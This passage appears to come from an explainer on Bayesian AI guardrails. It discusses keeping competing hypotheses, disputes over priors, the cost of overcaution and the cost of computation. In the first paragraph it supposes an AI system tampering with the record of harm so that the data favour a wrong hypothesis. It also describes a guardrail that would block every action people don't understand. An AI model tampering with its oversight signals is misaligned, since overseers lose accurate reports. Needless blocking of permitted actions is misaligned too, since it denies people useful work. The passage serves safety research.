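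Bengio and colleagues give a more ordinary case in their 2024 paper. One hypothesis is that a signal means harm has occurred, and another is that it means somebody has recorded harm. The two agree while the recording works, so the data from that period don't change their relative weights. If an AI system tampers with the record, the new data favour the second hypothesis, which is wrong. But before any tampering, a small enough α keeps both hypotheses, and a guardrail that takes the correct one into account could block the attempt.

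The 2026 paper responds to the wider worry by assuming a broad, neutral prior, under which the mechanisms needed for a difficult, coordinated harm should occupy little of the space of models. Christiano disputes this for the universal prior. The paper's safety bound can't resolve this disagreement, because it concerns predictors that depart from the posterior, and here the problem would lie in the posterior itself.

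### Overcaution and cost

Heeding every plausible hypothesis can make a system useless. For example, the hypothesis that an action is harmful whenever people don't understand it is simple, and it fits all the examples if people only label actions they do understand. A guardrail that keeps this hypothesis would block every action people don't understand. Cohen and colleagues' learner avoids this problem because each question it asks gets an answer, which counts against the models that were wrong. But blocking an action gives no evidence about whether it would have done harm. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

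The other open problem is the amount of computation required. Exact averaging is infeasible, and samplers that move in small steps tend to stay near one group of good theories. In his talk, Bengio proposes training a neural network to predict where other good theories lie from the pattern of those already found. If three lie at three corners of a rectangle, the network might predict a fourth at the remaining corner. According to the 2024 paper, approximating the kept set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

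Engineers can save computation by running several networks only for decisions where a mistake would be serious. In the example with A and B, learning which hypothesis is true would be worth 4.5 per decision. If the worst outcome is a mislabelled photograph, even a second network may not be worth running.
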